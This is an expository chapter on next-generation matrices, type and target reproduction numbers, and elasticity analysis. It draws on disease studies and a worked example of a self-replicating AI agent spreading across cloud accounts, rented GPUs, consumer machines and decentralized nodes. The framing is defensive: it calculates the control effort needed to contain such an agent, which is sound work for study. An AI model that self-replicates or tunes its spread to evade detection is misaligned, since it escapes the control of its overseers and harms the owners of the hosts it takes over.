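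The two causes can be separated in malaria data from Uganda. In *Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading*, Cooper, Kang and colleagues (2019) analysed mosquito counts from 330 households at three sites over 42 to 69 months. The top 15 to 18 per cent of individual counts contained 82 to 85 per cent of the mosquitoes, close to the 20/80 rule. But different households had the highest counts in different months. When they ranked households by their long-term tendency to attract mosquitoes, the top 27 or 28 per cent received about 72 per cent of bites at two sites, and the top 41 per cent received 59 per cent at the third. About half the total variance came from short-lived environmental changes, such as wind and rain, and from measurement error.

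Only lasting differences in how often people are bitten can raise R0, because the same person must be bitten often both before infection, when they can catch it, and afterwards, when they can pass it on. Cooper and colleagues estimate that these differences multiply R0 by about 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the site. They expect only modest gains from targeting the worst-affected households.

### How general the 20/80 rule is

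Later studies agree that transmission is often concentrated, but not that the split is always 20/80. Some also measure a different quantity from the original rule, which concerns contributions to R0. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease*, for example, states the rule in terms of infections per case, with 20 per cent of cases causing 80 per cent of secondary cases.

The contact-based version fits Scottish sheep farms well. According to *Sheep Movement Networks and the Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, removing the 20 per cent of farms with the largest contributions reduced R0 by at least 90 per cent in each of four years. Choosing the farms from the previous year's records still reduced it by 85 to 94 per cent, so the differences between farms lasted from one year to the next. *Food availability leads to more connected contact networks*, a study of deermice, found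 that 20 per cent of the animals made 50 per cent of contacts, compared with 77 per cent in earlier work. The lower figure can still be consistent with the rule, because 50 per cent of contacts can correspond to 80 per cent of R0.

Infectiousness can also be concentrated in a few hosts. *Quantifying the Contribution of Hosts with Different Parasite Concentrations* estimates that about 3 per cent of people infected with visceral leishmaniasis in northern Ethiopia caused about 60 per cent of transmission, because sandflies that bit them were more likely to pick up the parasite. Treating these people could be very effective, but their infectiousness raises R0 above its value in a uniform population only if they are also easier to infect.

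Infection trees are weaker evidence for a core. *Variant evolution graph* inferred who infected whom from coronavirus genomes in four countries, and the top 20 per cent of hosts had between 60 and 91 per cent of the onward links. A complete tree averages just under one onward infection per host. At that average, chance would give the top 20 per cent about 65 per cent of the links even if all hosts were identical and had constant rates, so the lowest of the four results can be explained without a core.

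Estimates of k also vary widely. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* collected 60 estimates, and 90 per cent were below 1, but those for MERS alone ranged from 0.06 to 2.94. Taube, Miller and Drake (2022), in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, show that estimates depend strongly on how missing data are handled. For SARS, their median was 0.06 when they assumed that cases with no recorded onward infections had caused none, and 0.87 when they left those cases out. The true value probably lies between the two.

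Taube and colleagues also found that superspreaders infected other superspreaders more often than expected in 12 of 18 trees. This would fit a core whose members preferentially infect each other. However, investigators are more likely to study outbreaks with superspreading, and only four trees had enough superspreaders for the comparison under the second assumption.

### Evidence for a core among computing hosts

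In the four-type example, consumer machines are 72 per cent of infected hosts on any day, but they cause only about 31 per cent of new infections, the same share as rented GPUs and cloud accounts. Deleting a type from the matrix, much as Woolhouse and colleagues removed hosts, gives another ranking:

| Host type removed | Fall in R0 |
|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 33% |
| Rented GPUs | 31% |
| Consumer machines | 23% |
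| Decentralized nodes | 5% |

A rented GPU infects more hosts than a cloud account does, but cloud accounts receive more of the new infections. Receiving matters as much as sending: a class that only sends copies, such as servers that a criminal rents to launch attacks and that no copy ever infects, adds no more to R0 than one that only receives them. (The full contribution also depends on what the newly infected hosts go on to infect, which ecologists call reproductive value.)

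The matrix alone cannot show whether any type is a core group, because it does not give the number of vulnerable hosts of each type. Rented GPUs account for 20 per cent of new infections and 31 per cent of onward spread. They would be a core group in a loose sense if they made up 2 per cent of all vulnerable hosts, but not if they made up 30 per cent.

To identify a core, investigators would need to know how many vulnerable hosts each class contains, how quickly those hosts become infected, and where the infections come from. A core class should have a high rate of new infections per vulnerable host, and each infected host in it should infect many others. Counting currently infected machines instead would overrepresent classes in which infections last longer.

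Repeat infections can help identify the hosts most likely to catch an infection. In an American study that Hethcote and Yorke cite, 492 of 7,347 clinic patients had repeated infections, and this 7 per cent accounted for 29 per cent of the clinic's cases. The equivalent for computers would be accounts or machines that an agent infects again soon after someone cleans them. Investigators would first have to rule out incomplete cleaning, just as doctors had to distinguish reinfection from failed treatment.

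Tracing each copy back to its source shows how much each class transmits. If a class makes up 10 per cent of newly infected hosts but is the source of 40 per cent of infections, its infected hosts cause four times as many infections as the average. Investigators should then check whether the same class, or the same providers within it, stands out again in later records. If the leading hosts change every month, as many of the Ugandan households did, the apparent core may be mostly due to chance.

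## Calculating the effort needed when control targets one host class or route

Once defenders know which host class contributes most to spread, they need to know how much of its transmission to block. The usual fraction to block, 1 − 1/R0, is correct only if control reduces every entry of the next-generation matrix in the same proportion, because R0 then falls in that proportion too. In the four-type example, blocking 6.2 per cent of all infections lowers R0 from 1.066 to 1. If a provider blocks 6.2 per cent of the infections of cloud accounts and no others are blocked, R0 falls only to about 1.04 and the agent keeps spreading.

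In *A new method for estimating the effort required*, Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003) proposed the type-reproduction number, T, as a threshold for control aimed at particular host types, and they developed it further in 2007. T appeared earlier as a test for two types. If T can be calculated for a type, the fraction to block in that type is 1 − 1/T.

### Following chains back to the target type

T is the expected number of new infections in the target type that one infected host of that type causes, directly or through chains of infection in other types. Each chain ends when it first returns to the target type, because any later infections count toward the host infected at that point.

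When control targets cloud accounts, one infected account directly infects 0.4 other accounts, 0.2 consumer machines, 0.3 rented GPUs and 0.1 decentralized nodes. The non-cloud hosts then infect 0.30 consumer machines, 0.13 GPUs and 0.09 nodes, which in turn infect 0.25, 0.09 and 0.05, and so on. These figures exclude chains that pass through another cloud account. The table gives the totals over all these generations, including the cloud accounts they infect.

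| Source of the new cloud infections | Expected number of such hosts | Cloud accounts infected by each | Cloud accounts infected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original cloud account | 1 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| Consumer machines in the chains | 1.419 | 0.3 | 0.426 |
| Rented GPUs in the chains | 0.732 | 0.5 | 0.366 |
| Decentralized nodes in the chains | 0.352 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| Total (T) | | | 1.227 |

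In matrix form,

T = k + a(I − M)⁻¹b.

Here k is the target type's diagonal entry, and b is the column of infections that one target host causes in the other types. M is the next-generation matrix with the target type's row and column deleted, and a is the row of infections that the other types cause in the target type. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse adds up the generations, since (I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + …

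Every chain in the count ends with the infection of a cloud account. If a provider makes a fraction v of accounts immune, the same fraction of these final infections fails, which multiplies T by 1 − v. T and R0 are always on the same side of 1, so the agent dies out once (1 − v)T is below 1. With T = 1.227, v must exceed 1 − 1/1.227, or about 18.5 per cent.

The sum over generations is finite only if the other types cannot sustain spread by themselves, which means that the dominant eigenvalue of M must be below 1. Decentralized nodes fail this condition, because the other three types reach 1.009 without them, so T does not exist for nodes. (Removing every node would still help, since blocking just under 1 per cent of the remaining infections would then be enough.)

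An analyst has to check the condition separately, because software will usually return a number even when the condition fails. For decentralized nodes the formula gives −4.8, which is obviously wrong, but the error can be harder to see. Suppose two types have diagonal entries of 0.9 and 2, and their cross-entries multiply to 0.1. For the first type the formula gives 0.9 + 0.1/(1 − 2) = 0.8, which suggests that the replicator is dying out, even though the second type at least doubles its infections every generation.

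### Control fractions for the example matrix

The same method works if control covers several types equally. Following chains until they return to any targeted type gives a smaller matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue is T.

| Host types under control | T | Share of their infections to block |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.066 (equal to R0) | 6.2% |
| Cloud accounts, consumer machines, rented GPUs | 1.071 | 6.7% |
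| Cloud accounts, rented GPUs | 1.109 | 9.8% |
| Cloud accounts, consumer machines | 1.110 | 9.9% |
| Consumer machines, rented GPUs | 1.117 | 10.5% |
| Cloud accounts | 1.227 | 18% |
| Rented GPUs | 1.259 | 21% |
| Consumer machines | 1.286 | 22% |
| Decentralized nodes | Does not exist | No share is enough |

If defenders already control the other three types, adding decentralized nodes makes little difference. Leaving out any of the other types matters more.

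The number of hosts defenders would have to protect depends on the size of each host class as well as the percentage. If there were a million vulnerable consumer machines, 200,000 cloud accounts and 20,000 rented GPUs, the single-type shares would be about 222,000 machines, 37,000 accounts or 4,100 GPUs.

Protecting one type heavily can take about as much effort as protecting two types lightly. In one example from Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche (2019), in *A general theory for target reproduction numbers*, each infected person infects 0.5 people in their own group and 0.6 in the other. R0 is 1.1, so vaccinating 9.1 per cent of both groups would stop the spread, as would vaccinating 18.0 per cent of one. If the groups are equal in size, treating one group takes slightly fewer doses. In a second example the two entries are swapped. The share for a single group rises to 18.4 per cent, and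 treating both groups becomes slightly better. (Lewis and colleagues print a T of 1.11 for the second example, but their formula gives 1.225.)

Stronger mixing within groups can make single-group control much harder. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size and each infected person causes 1.5 infections. If half of these infections occur in the person's own group, T is 3, and defenders must immunize 67 per cent of one group, or 33 per cent of the whole population. If 60 per cent occur within the group, T is 4.5 and the shares rise to 78 and 39 per cent. If two thirds or more of infections occur within the group, the untreated group can sustain spread by itself, so immunizing only the other group cannot stop it.

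Di Domenico, Reichmuth and Althaus (2025), in *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, found the same pattern in models based on Swiss contact surveys. The surveys did not record the education or neighbourhood of the people whom participants met, so they generated 10,000 contact matrices that fitted the available data. The more people mixed within their own social group in these matrices, the less likely it was that controlling one group could stop an epidemic, and the more effort it took when it could. An estimate of T that relies on an assumed mixing pattern is therefore a weak basis for deciding to control only one type.

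### Protecting hosts and stopping them from infecting others

A security update that stops cloud accounts from becoming infected reduces the cloud-account row of K. Suspending infected accounts sooner reduces the cloud-account column. The two measures have the same T, because every chain that leaves cloud accounts and returns to them starts with an entry in the column and ends with an entry in the row. For direct infections between cloud accounts, the two entries are the same. Reducing either the row or the column by 18 per cent therefore reduces every contribution to T by 18 per cent.

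For faster removal, Roberts gives the requirement as a fractional increase in the removal rate, which must exceed T − 1. The rate for cloud accounts would have to rise by 23 per cent, from 0.2 to about 0.245 per day, shortening the mean infected lifetime from 5 days to 4.1. If control targeted rented GPUs instead, the mean infected lifetime would have to fall from 10 days to 7.9, and for consumer machines it would have to fall from 50 days to 39.

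The effects of the two measures multiply when defenders use both. If a provider protects a tenth of cloud accounts and shortens the infected lifetime of the rest by a tenth, T falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.227 ≈ 0.994, just below the threshold of 1.

### Vaccinating dogs against rabies in Tanzania

In northern Tanzania, both domestic dogs and wild carnivores spread rabies, which raised doubts about whether vaccinating dogs would be enough. In *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* (2012), Fitzpatrick, Hampson and colleagues used T to answer this question for the Ngorongoro and Serengeti districts. They treated dogs as one type and other animals, mostly wild carnivores, as the second.

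The data came from contact tracing of 1,001 suspected cases between 2002 and 2006. Investigators often could not tell which animal had infected which, so an algorithm used distances and dates to build 1,000 plausible infection trees. Fitzpatrick and colleagues then drew 10,000 values for each matrix entry and calculated T for each draw.

| | Ngorongoro | Serengeti |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs infected by one dog | 1.16 | 1.09 |
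| Other animals infected by one dog | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Dogs infected by one other animal | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Other animals infected by one other animal | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| R0 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| T for dogs | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Share of dogs that must stay vaccinated | 23% | 17% |
| Same share, for 95% confidence | 39% | 25% |
| Share to vaccinate in each annual campaign | 39% | 30% |
| Same share, for 95% confidence | 67% | 42% |

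The other animals cannot sustain rabies without dogs, so T is defined for dogs. Chains of infection through other animals add little to T. At the central estimates for Ngorongoro, they contribute 0.49 × 0.13/(1 − 0.39), or about 0.10, compared with 1.16 from direct infections between dogs.

Controlling rabies only in wildlife would fail at these estimates, because an infected dog infects more than one other dog on average. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for vaccinating dogs. The 95 per cent interval for the dog-to-dog entry is 0.85 to 1.54 in Ngorongoro and 0.98 to 1.21 in Serengeti. Both intervals include values below 1, so rabies in dogs may depend on infection from wildlife to persist.

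Annual campaigns have to reach more dogs than the threshold implies because coverage falls by about 40 per cent over the following year, as vaccinated dogs die and unvaccinated puppies are born. Even the highest share in the table is below the World Health Organization's annual target of 70 per cent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues still advise against a lower target because rabies often returns from neighbouring areas, and higher coverage would end the resulting outbreaks sooner.

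### Blocking one route

Some controls affect only one route between two types. A GPU provider might, for example, screen orders that come from cloud accounts without making GPUs any safer from other sources. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, introduced the target reproduction number for such cases. It applies to any chosen set of entries in K and equals the dominant eigenvalue of

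C(I − K + C)⁻¹,

where C contains the chosen entries and has zeros everywhere else. The matrix K − C represents the spread that control leaves untouched, and its dominant eigenvalue must be below 1. If every chosen entry falls by a fraction 1 − 1/T, where T is now the target reproduction number, R0 becomes exactly 1.

For a single route, T is the average number of infections that one infection on the route leads to when each chain next uses that route. Suppose that a cloud account has just infected a rented GPU. The chains from that GPU contain about 5.74 infected cloud accounts on average before they next use the cloud-to-GPU route. Each of these accounts infects an average of 0.3 GPUs, so T is 5.74 × 0.3 ≈ 1.721, and defenders must block 42 per cent of infections on the route.

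The example matrix has 15 non-zero routes, counting spread within a type. Only the following seven can stop the agent if defenders block one route and leave the rest alone:

| Route | Entry in K | T | Share to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account to rented GPU | 0.3 | 1.721 | 42% |
| Consumer machine to cloud account | 0.3 | 2.140 | 53% |
| Cloud account to cloud account | 0.4 | 2.310 | 57% |
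| Consumer machine to consumer machine | 0.5 | 2.336 | 57% |
| Rented GPU to consumer machine | 0.6 | 2.598 | 62% |
| Rented GPU to cloud account | 0.5 | 2.631 | 62% |
| Rented GPU to rented GPU | 0.3 | 7.246 | 86% |

The largest entry, for infections of consumer machines by rented GPUs, is not the best target because the agent can reach those machines in other ways and can spread from GPUs to other types of host. Shuai and colleagues prove that for a spreading infection, T rises whenever control covers fewer entries, so the required share for every single route is larger than the 18 per cent for cloud accounts as a whole.

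With only two types, blocking either direction between them requires the same proportional reduction. In a cholera model whose types are people and water, providing clean drinking water and disposing of faeces hygienically have the same T, because every chain from people through water and back uses each route once. With three or more types, the required reductions can differ, as they do for the two directions between cloud accounts and rented GPUs (42 and 62 per cent). They are equal if every loop through the matrix has the same product when reversed. In the example they differ because the loop through cloud accounts, GPUs and consumer machines is much stronger in one direction, as the subset test showed.

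Targeted control can eliminate a replicator only if the spread it leaves untouched is subcritical, and this can rule out controls that seem natural. In a model of Nipah virus, which infects bats, pigs and people, Shuai and colleagues show that reducing transmission among pigs cannot eliminate the virus if bats can sustain it by themselves.

### The 2015 correction and partial routes

The formula above is the corrected version from a 2015 erratum by Shuai and colleagues. The original 2013 formula selected whole rows and columns, which could include entries that control did not affect, so it was wrong for some sets of entries. It is still correct when control targets a single route or a single type. *Ticks on the Run*, a model of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in ticks, livestock and people, also uses the corrected version.

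The error can make a control seem easier than it is. Suppose defenders want to block spread in both directions between cloud accounts and rented GPUs. The 2013 formula also includes spread within each of these types, and gives a T of 1.170 and a required share to block of 15 per cent. The corrected formula gives 1.378 and 27 per cent. If defenders blocked only 15 per cent of the two routes, the agent would keep spreading.

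Lewis and colleagues extended the method to controls that affect only part of an entry. Suppose half of the 0.3 GPU infections caused by each cloud account come from paid rentals and half from stolen logins, and payment checks can stop only the paid half. The entry must fall to about 0.174, so the checks must block 84 per cent of the paid rentals. If paid rentals made up only a third of the entry, 0.2 would remain even with perfect checks, and the agent would survive.

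Lewis and colleagues also show that moving some infections from F to V gives the target reproduction number, T, for the infections left in F. In the earlier example of a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, the reproduction number of 1.5 is therefore T for control that affects only transmission from people with symptoms.

### Displacement to other hosts

Like the subset test, the calculation assumes that the agent does not redirect blocked infections to other hosts. Suppose defenders block 18 per cent of the infections of cloud accounts, but every blocked attempt instead infects a host of another type, with each source dividing these infections among the other types in the same proportions as before. R0 then falls only from 1.066 to about 1.065.

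Suspending infected accounts sooner is less vulnerable to this problem because it ends the source's activity, so there are no blocked attempts to redirect. If the agent can choose its targets, protecting accounts is therefore no longer equivalent to removing the agent from them. An analyst who expects displacement should change all the affected matrix entries and recalculate R0.

### Imperfect and uneven coverage

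The shares to block are shares of infections that control prevents. If a security measure prevents only half of the attacks on the accounts that use it, 37 per cent of cloud accounts must use it to block the required 18 per cent of infections. A weaker measure may not be enough even with full coverage. For example, a filter that stops 40 per cent of infections on the cloud-to-GPU route cannot reach the required 42 per cent.

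Coverage also has to reach the hosts most at risk. Suppose half of all cloud accounts receive 90 per cent of infections, but all the protected accounts are in the other half. Protecting 18 per cent of all accounts would block less than 4 per cent of infections. Such a mismatch is likely if careful account holders are harder to infect and quicker to install updates. Defenders could split the accounts into two types, or measure the share of infections blocked instead of the share of accounts protected.

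The protected share may shrink, as it does between dog vaccination campaigns. New cloud accounts may start without protection, and consumer machines may lose it when their owners reinstall old software. The threshold applies to the lowest coverage between campaigns, not the coverage on the day a campaign ends.

### How fast infections decline

Meeting the threshold exactly only stops growth. If defenders blocked 20 per cent of the infections of cloud accounts, slightly more than the threshold, R0 would be about 0.995, and the number of infected hosts would take roughly eight years to halve.

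A control that gives a lower T can also produce a slower decline. Blocking half the infections of cloud accounts reduces their T to 0.613, and infections then halve about every 175 days. Halving the infected lifetime of consumer machines reduces their T only to 0.643, but infections halve about every 114 days, because the control removes copies from the hosts that keep them longest. Defenders who need results by a particular date therefore need to calculate the daily growth rate under each control as well as T.

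## Ranking interventions by sensitivity and elasticity

Defenders may be unable to bring R0 below 1 straight away, so they need to know which partial measure reduces it most. An analyst can find out by changing the model's parameters slightly, one at a time, and calculating how much R0 changes. The sensitivity of R0 to a parameter is the change in R0 per unit change in that parameter. The elasticity is the percentage change in R0 for a one per cent change in the parameter. Elasticities have no units, so they are easier to compare across parameters measured in different units, such as days of infection and attacks per day.

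For the worm with one host type, R0 is the infection rate multiplied by the infected lifetime, so the elasticity of R0 with respect to each is 1. With several host types, the effect of a change also depends on how many infected hosts it applies to and on how many further infections the resulting infections cause.

### The long-run value of an infected host

Suppose one outbreak starts with a hundred infected cloud accounts and another with a hundred infected rented GPUs. In the fifth generation, the first outbreak has about 140 infected hosts and the second about 203. Both then grow by a factor of 1.066 per generation, so the second remains 1.46 times as large as the first. This ratio is the reproductive value of a rented GPU relative to a cloud account. On the same scale, a consumer machine has a value of 0.79 and a decentralized node 0.72.

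Together these values form the left eigenvector of the next-generation matrix, the row v for which vK = R0v. For each type j,

vⱼ = (sum over i of vᵢkᵢⱼ)/R0.

A host's value is therefore the total value of the hosts it infects, divided by R0. For a rented GPU this is (0.5 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 1.46 + 0.2 × 0.72)/1.066 = 1.46. A rented GPU infects 1.6 times as many hosts as a cloud account, but many of them are consumer machines, which have low value.

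### Deriving sensitivity and elasticity

The settled mix of new infections is the right eigenvector w, for which Kw = R0w. If the matrix changes by a small amount dK, the reproduction number and the mix change too:

(K + dK)(w + dw) = (R0 + dR0)(w + dw).

Subtracting Kw = R0w and ignoring products of two small changes leaves

K dw + dK w = R0 dw + dR0 w.

Now multiply both sides by v from the left. Because vK = R0v, the terms with dw cancel, and

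dR0 = (v dK w)/(vw),

where vw is the sum of vᵢwᵢ. For a single entry this gives

sensitivity = vᵢwⱼ/(vw) and elasticity = kᵢⱼvᵢwⱼ/(R0 × vw).

An entry has a high sensitivity if its source type is common among new infections and its recipient type has a high reproductive value.

The elasticities of all the entries add up to 1 because the sum of kᵢⱼvᵢwⱼ is vKw, which equals R0 × vw. Correspondingly, raising every entry by 1 per cent raises R0 by 1 per cent. Each entry's elasticity is also the expected share of steps that would use its transmission route if an investigator picked an infection many generations into the outbreak and traced it back through its chain of sources.

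| Elasticity of each entry | From cloud accounts | From consumer machines | From rented GPUs | From decentralized nodes | Total by recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Consumer machines | 0.050 | 0.137 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| Rented GPUs | 0.138 | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.30 |
| Decentralized nodes | 0.023 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
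| Total by source | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1 |

Rented GPUs account for 20 per cent of new infections but 30 per cent of the ancestors, because their infections lead to more later infections. The totals by source and by recipient are equal because each ancestor in a line was infected once and passed the infection on once.

Elasticity is zero for any transmission route that does not yet exist, so it cannot show how much R0 would rise if that route opened. In the example, infected consumer machines never infect decentralized nodes, but the sensitivity of R0 to that entry is 0.27. If each infected consumer machine began to infect an average of 0.1 nodes, R0 would rise to about 1.09.

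### Shorter lifetimes and their costs

Shortening a type's infected lifetime by 10 per cent reduces every entry in its column of K by 10 per cent, so R0 should fall by about 10 per cent times that type's elasticity. The table gives the exact results, with invented costs for each change.

| Host type | Mean infected lifetime (days) | New R0 | Fall in R0 | Cost | Fall per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
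| Cloud accounts | 5 to 4.5 | 1.030 | 3.4% | $200,000 | 1.7% |
| Rented GPUs | 10 to 9 | 1.034 | 3.0% | $100,000 | 3.0% |
| Consumer machines | 50 to 45 | 1.035 | 2.9% | $900,000 | 0.3% |
| Decentralized nodes | 25 to 22.5 | 1.059 | 0.7% | $20,000 | 3.5% |

Cloud accounts rank first by elasticity but third by value for money. Decentralized nodes move from last to first, but spending on them soon stops helping, because removing every node would still leave R0 at 1.009. If cost were proportional to the reduction, shortening the lifetime of rented GPUs by 21 per cent would bring R0 to 1 for about $210,000. In practice, each further reduction is likely to cost more than the last, so an analyst should recalculate the ranking as spending proceeds.

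The ranking also depends on what counts as an equal change. Gromov, Bulla and Romero-Severson (2019), in *Systematic evaluation of the population-level effects of alternative treatment strategies*, use the two eigenvectors to compare treatments that each remove a small extra fraction of infected hosts per day. If defenders could inspect and clean an extra one in a thousand infected hosts of one type each day, R0 would fall by about 1.4 per cent for consumer machines, 0.3 per cent for rented GPUs and 0.2 per cent for either of the other types. The same extra inspection rate shortens a fifty-day infection by a much larger percentage than a five-day one.

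Gromov and colleagues also prove that the effects of several small treatments add up. This works well in the example, where the separate falls in R0 for cloud accounts and rented GPUs total 6.4 per cent, and shortening both lifetimes by 10 per cent does bring R0 just below 1.

### Malaria

Chitnis, Hyman and Cushing (2008), in *Determining Important Parameters in the Spread of Malaria Through the Sensitivity Analysis*, calculated elasticities for a malaria model with 17 parameters. They used one set of parameter values for places with low transmission, where R0 is 1.1, and another for places with high transmission, where it is 4.4. Both R0 values are per generation. Using R0 per cycle instead would double every elasticity without changing the ranking.

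They also calculated how each parameter affects the share of people who are infectious once the disease has settled at a steady level. The table gives the percentage change in that share for a 1 per cent rise in each parameter.

| Parameter | R0, low transmission | R0, high transmission | Infectious people, low transmission | Infectious people, high transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito biting rate | +0.76 | +0.80 | +5.7 | +0.09 |
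| Chance of infection per bite on a person | +0.50 | +0.50 | +3.9 | +0.07 |
| Mosquito birth rate | −0.46 | −0.39 | −3.4 | −0.03 |
| Human recovery rate | −0.43 | −0.30 | −3.8 | −0.86 |
| Rate at which people lose immunity | −0.05 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.61 |

The biting rate has the largest effect on R0 in both settings, which favours bed nets and indoor spraying. But where transmission is high, about 94 per cent of people are infected or recently recovered, and slightly reducing bites would hardly change that. Prompt treatment, which speeds recovery, reduces the number of infectious people much more in that setting. The elasticity of R0 is therefore a poor guide to reducing harm from an infection that is already widespread.

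Chitnis and colleagues call the analysis a first step and say that the model needs testing against field data before it guides policy. Wallace et al. (2014) say more generally that malaria models are rarely validated against real data and usually take their parameters from several sources. They cite this model as an example because its mosquito numbers include an estimate from western Kenya.

### Viruses that ticks carry

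A virus can spread among ticks in three ways. In systemic transmission, a tick infects an animal, which then infects other ticks that bite it. In co-feeding transmission, an infected tick passes the virus to another tick feeding close by on the same animal, even if the animal has no virus in its blood. In vertical transmission, a female tick infects her eggs. The elasticities of the next-generation matrix's entries add up to 1, so adding those for one route gives that route's share of the total. Davis calls such sums composite elasticities in *Transmission Graphs and Next-Generation Matrices for Complex Tick-Borne Disease Systems*.

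Hartemink and colleagues (2008) and Matser and colleagues (2009) applied next-generation matrices to tick-borne infections. *Persistence of Pathogens with Short Infectious Periods in Seasonal Tick Populations* (Nonaka, Ebel and Wearing, 2010) followed their method closely to study Powassan virus, which causes encephalitis in North America. Animals can pass on this virus for only two or three days. Ticks feed in different months at different stages of life, so Nonaka and colleagues used 15 types, defined by stage and month of infection. They obtained each matrix entry by introducing one infected tick or animal into a simulated population and counting the infections it caused.

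The virus died out whenever Nonaka and colleagues switched off co-feeding transmission, but it could persist without either of the other routes. The route with the highest elasticity was less certain, because co-feeding and systemic transmission swapped places as the assumed rate of co-feeding transmission rose. Laboratory experiments had measured high rates, but the team treated these as upper limits because the conditions were unnatural. The rate still needs to be measured in the wild.

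The best stage of the tick's life to target also varied. If few eggs became infected, the parameters for nymphs (the middle stage) had the highest elasticities, because nymphs infected larvae that fed beside them. When more eggs became infected, the parameters for larvae mattered more.

According to the later review *Co-feeding transmission in Lyme disease pathogens*, modelling studies generally find co-feeding critical for tick-borne encephalitis virus but unnecessary for the bacteria that cause Lyme disease. In *Assessing systemic and non-systemic transmission risk of tick-borne encephalitis virus in Hungary*, removing co-feeding lowered the estimated R0 by 25 to 33 per cent, to between 0.84 and 1.34 depending on the year, so the virus could still have spread in years when R0 stayed above 1. These percentages measure the effect of removing a whole route, which can differ considerably from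 the route's elasticity.

If it is unclear whether a transmission route exists, one can build the matrix with and without it. *Using mechanistic models to highlight research priorities for tick-borne zoonotic diseases* does this for the infection of tick eggs in Kyasanur Forest disease in India.

### When elasticities mislead

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change from one set of parameter values, so extrapolating it to a large change can exaggerate the benefit. If defenders raised the removal rate of consumer machines from 0.02 to 0.03 per day, R0 would fall by 9 per cent, whereas extrapolating from the elasticity gives 15 per cent. The actual fall is smaller because further cuts to the lifetime of infections on consumer machines matter less as those infections become rarer.

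Elasticities also depend on the starting values. If infected consumer machines really lasted 100 days instead of 50, their elasticity would be 0.57 and that of cloud accounts only 0.21, so consumer machines would rank first. An elasticity can even change sign. In the malaria model, a higher mosquito birth rate lowers R0 at the original death rate, because crowding makes mosquitoes die younger and fewer live long enough for the parasite to mature. When Chitnis and colleagues raised the part of the death rate that does not depend on crowding from 0.033 to 0.123 per day, R0's elasticity with respect to the birth rate went from −0.46 to +8.1. With so few mosquitoes, their number affected R0 more than their lifespan did. Someone who saw only the original figure could wrongly conclude that protecting mosquito breeding sites would reduce malaria.

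Blocking the transmission route with the highest elasticity may not be enough to stop the spread. For a cholera outbreak in Angola in 2006, Van den Driessche gives an R0 of 5.89, with an elasticity of 0.82 for infection through water and 0.18 for direct infection between people. Water is the first priority, but perfectly clean water would still leave a reproduction number of 1.05 from direct infection.

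An elasticity usually measures the effect of changing one parameter alone, but real parameters often change together. In van den Driessche's anthrax model, animals catch the disease partly by eating infected carcasses. The elasticity of R0 is +0.91 for the rate of infection from carcasses and −0.96 for the rate at which animals consume them. If animals ate carcasses faster, both rates would probably rise, and the two effects would almost cancel out. (Van den Driessche's discussion recommends faster carcass decay, but in the equations the −0.96 is for consumption, and the elasticity for decay is only −0.04.) The same could happen with an AI agent if spreading faster made it easier to detect. If the infection rate of cloud accounts rose by 1 per cent and each account stayed infected for 1 per cent less time, R0 would remain almost unchanged.

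If one parameter appears in several entries, its elasticity combines its effects through all of them. A weakness that made cloud accounts easier to infect and better at infecting others, in equal proportion, would have an elasticity of about 0.67 (the sum of two terms that each round to 0.34). The mosquito biting rate often ranks highly for the same reason, because it affects transmission in both directions.

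Some influential parameters are hard to change. The rate at which people lose immunity is the second most influential parameter for malaria prevalence where transmission is high, but no current intervention can easily change it. For an AI agent, the number of attacks each copy makes per day would have an elasticity of 1 if every entry in the next-generation matrix were proportional to it. Defenders cannot set that number directly, though they may be able to limit it through network rules. Calculating elasticities for available actions, such as faster suspension or stricter payment checks, is more useful than calculating them for every parameter in the model.

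### Varying all the inputs at once

Moving one input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed shows the effect of larger changes. Suppose the mean infected lifetime is between 4 and 6 days for cloud accounts and between 25 and 100 days for consumer machines. R0 then ranges from 0.995 to 1.14 when only the cloud lifetime varies, and from 0.93 to 1.43 when only the consumer lifetime varies. Cloud accounts have the higher elasticity, but uncertainty about the lifetime of consumer machines matters more because that lifetime is much less well known.

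Changing one input at a time can miss the benefit of combining interventions. Suppose a worm has reproduction numbers of 1.2 among servers and 1.1 among laptops, and neither type infects the other. R0 is the larger of the two, 1.2, so every laptop parameter has an elasticity of zero. But if defenders eliminate the worm from servers, R0 falls to 1.1 and depends entirely on laptops.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this problem by varying all the inputs together. Van den Driessche suggests Latin hypercube sampling, which works as follows for a thousand runs:

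1. Divide the plausible range of each input into a thousand equally likely slices.
2. Draw one value from every slice.
3. Combine the values of different inputs at random, using each value once.
4. Calculate R0 for each of the thousand combinations.

A global sensitivity analysis can rank inputs by how strongly each correlates with R0 after allowing for the others. Another method divides the variance of R0 among the inputs. It gives each input one share for its effect alone and another, at least as large, that also includes its interactions with other inputs. In a global analysis of a Zika model that van den Driessche describes, R0 was most sensitive to the biting and death rates of mosquitoes. *A simple model for the establishment of tick-borne pathogens of Ixodes scapularis* (Dunn, Davis and colleagues, 2013) applies global analysis to R0 for infections that the deer tick carries.

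Global sensitivity results depend on the range chosen for each input. If the ranges represent uncertainty, the top-ranked input is the one most worth measuring, but not necessarily the one most worth changing. Ranges used to choose between controls should represent how far defenders could change each input. Standard sampling also treats inputs as independent, so it can produce impossible combinations if, for example, faster-spreading agents are always easier to detect.

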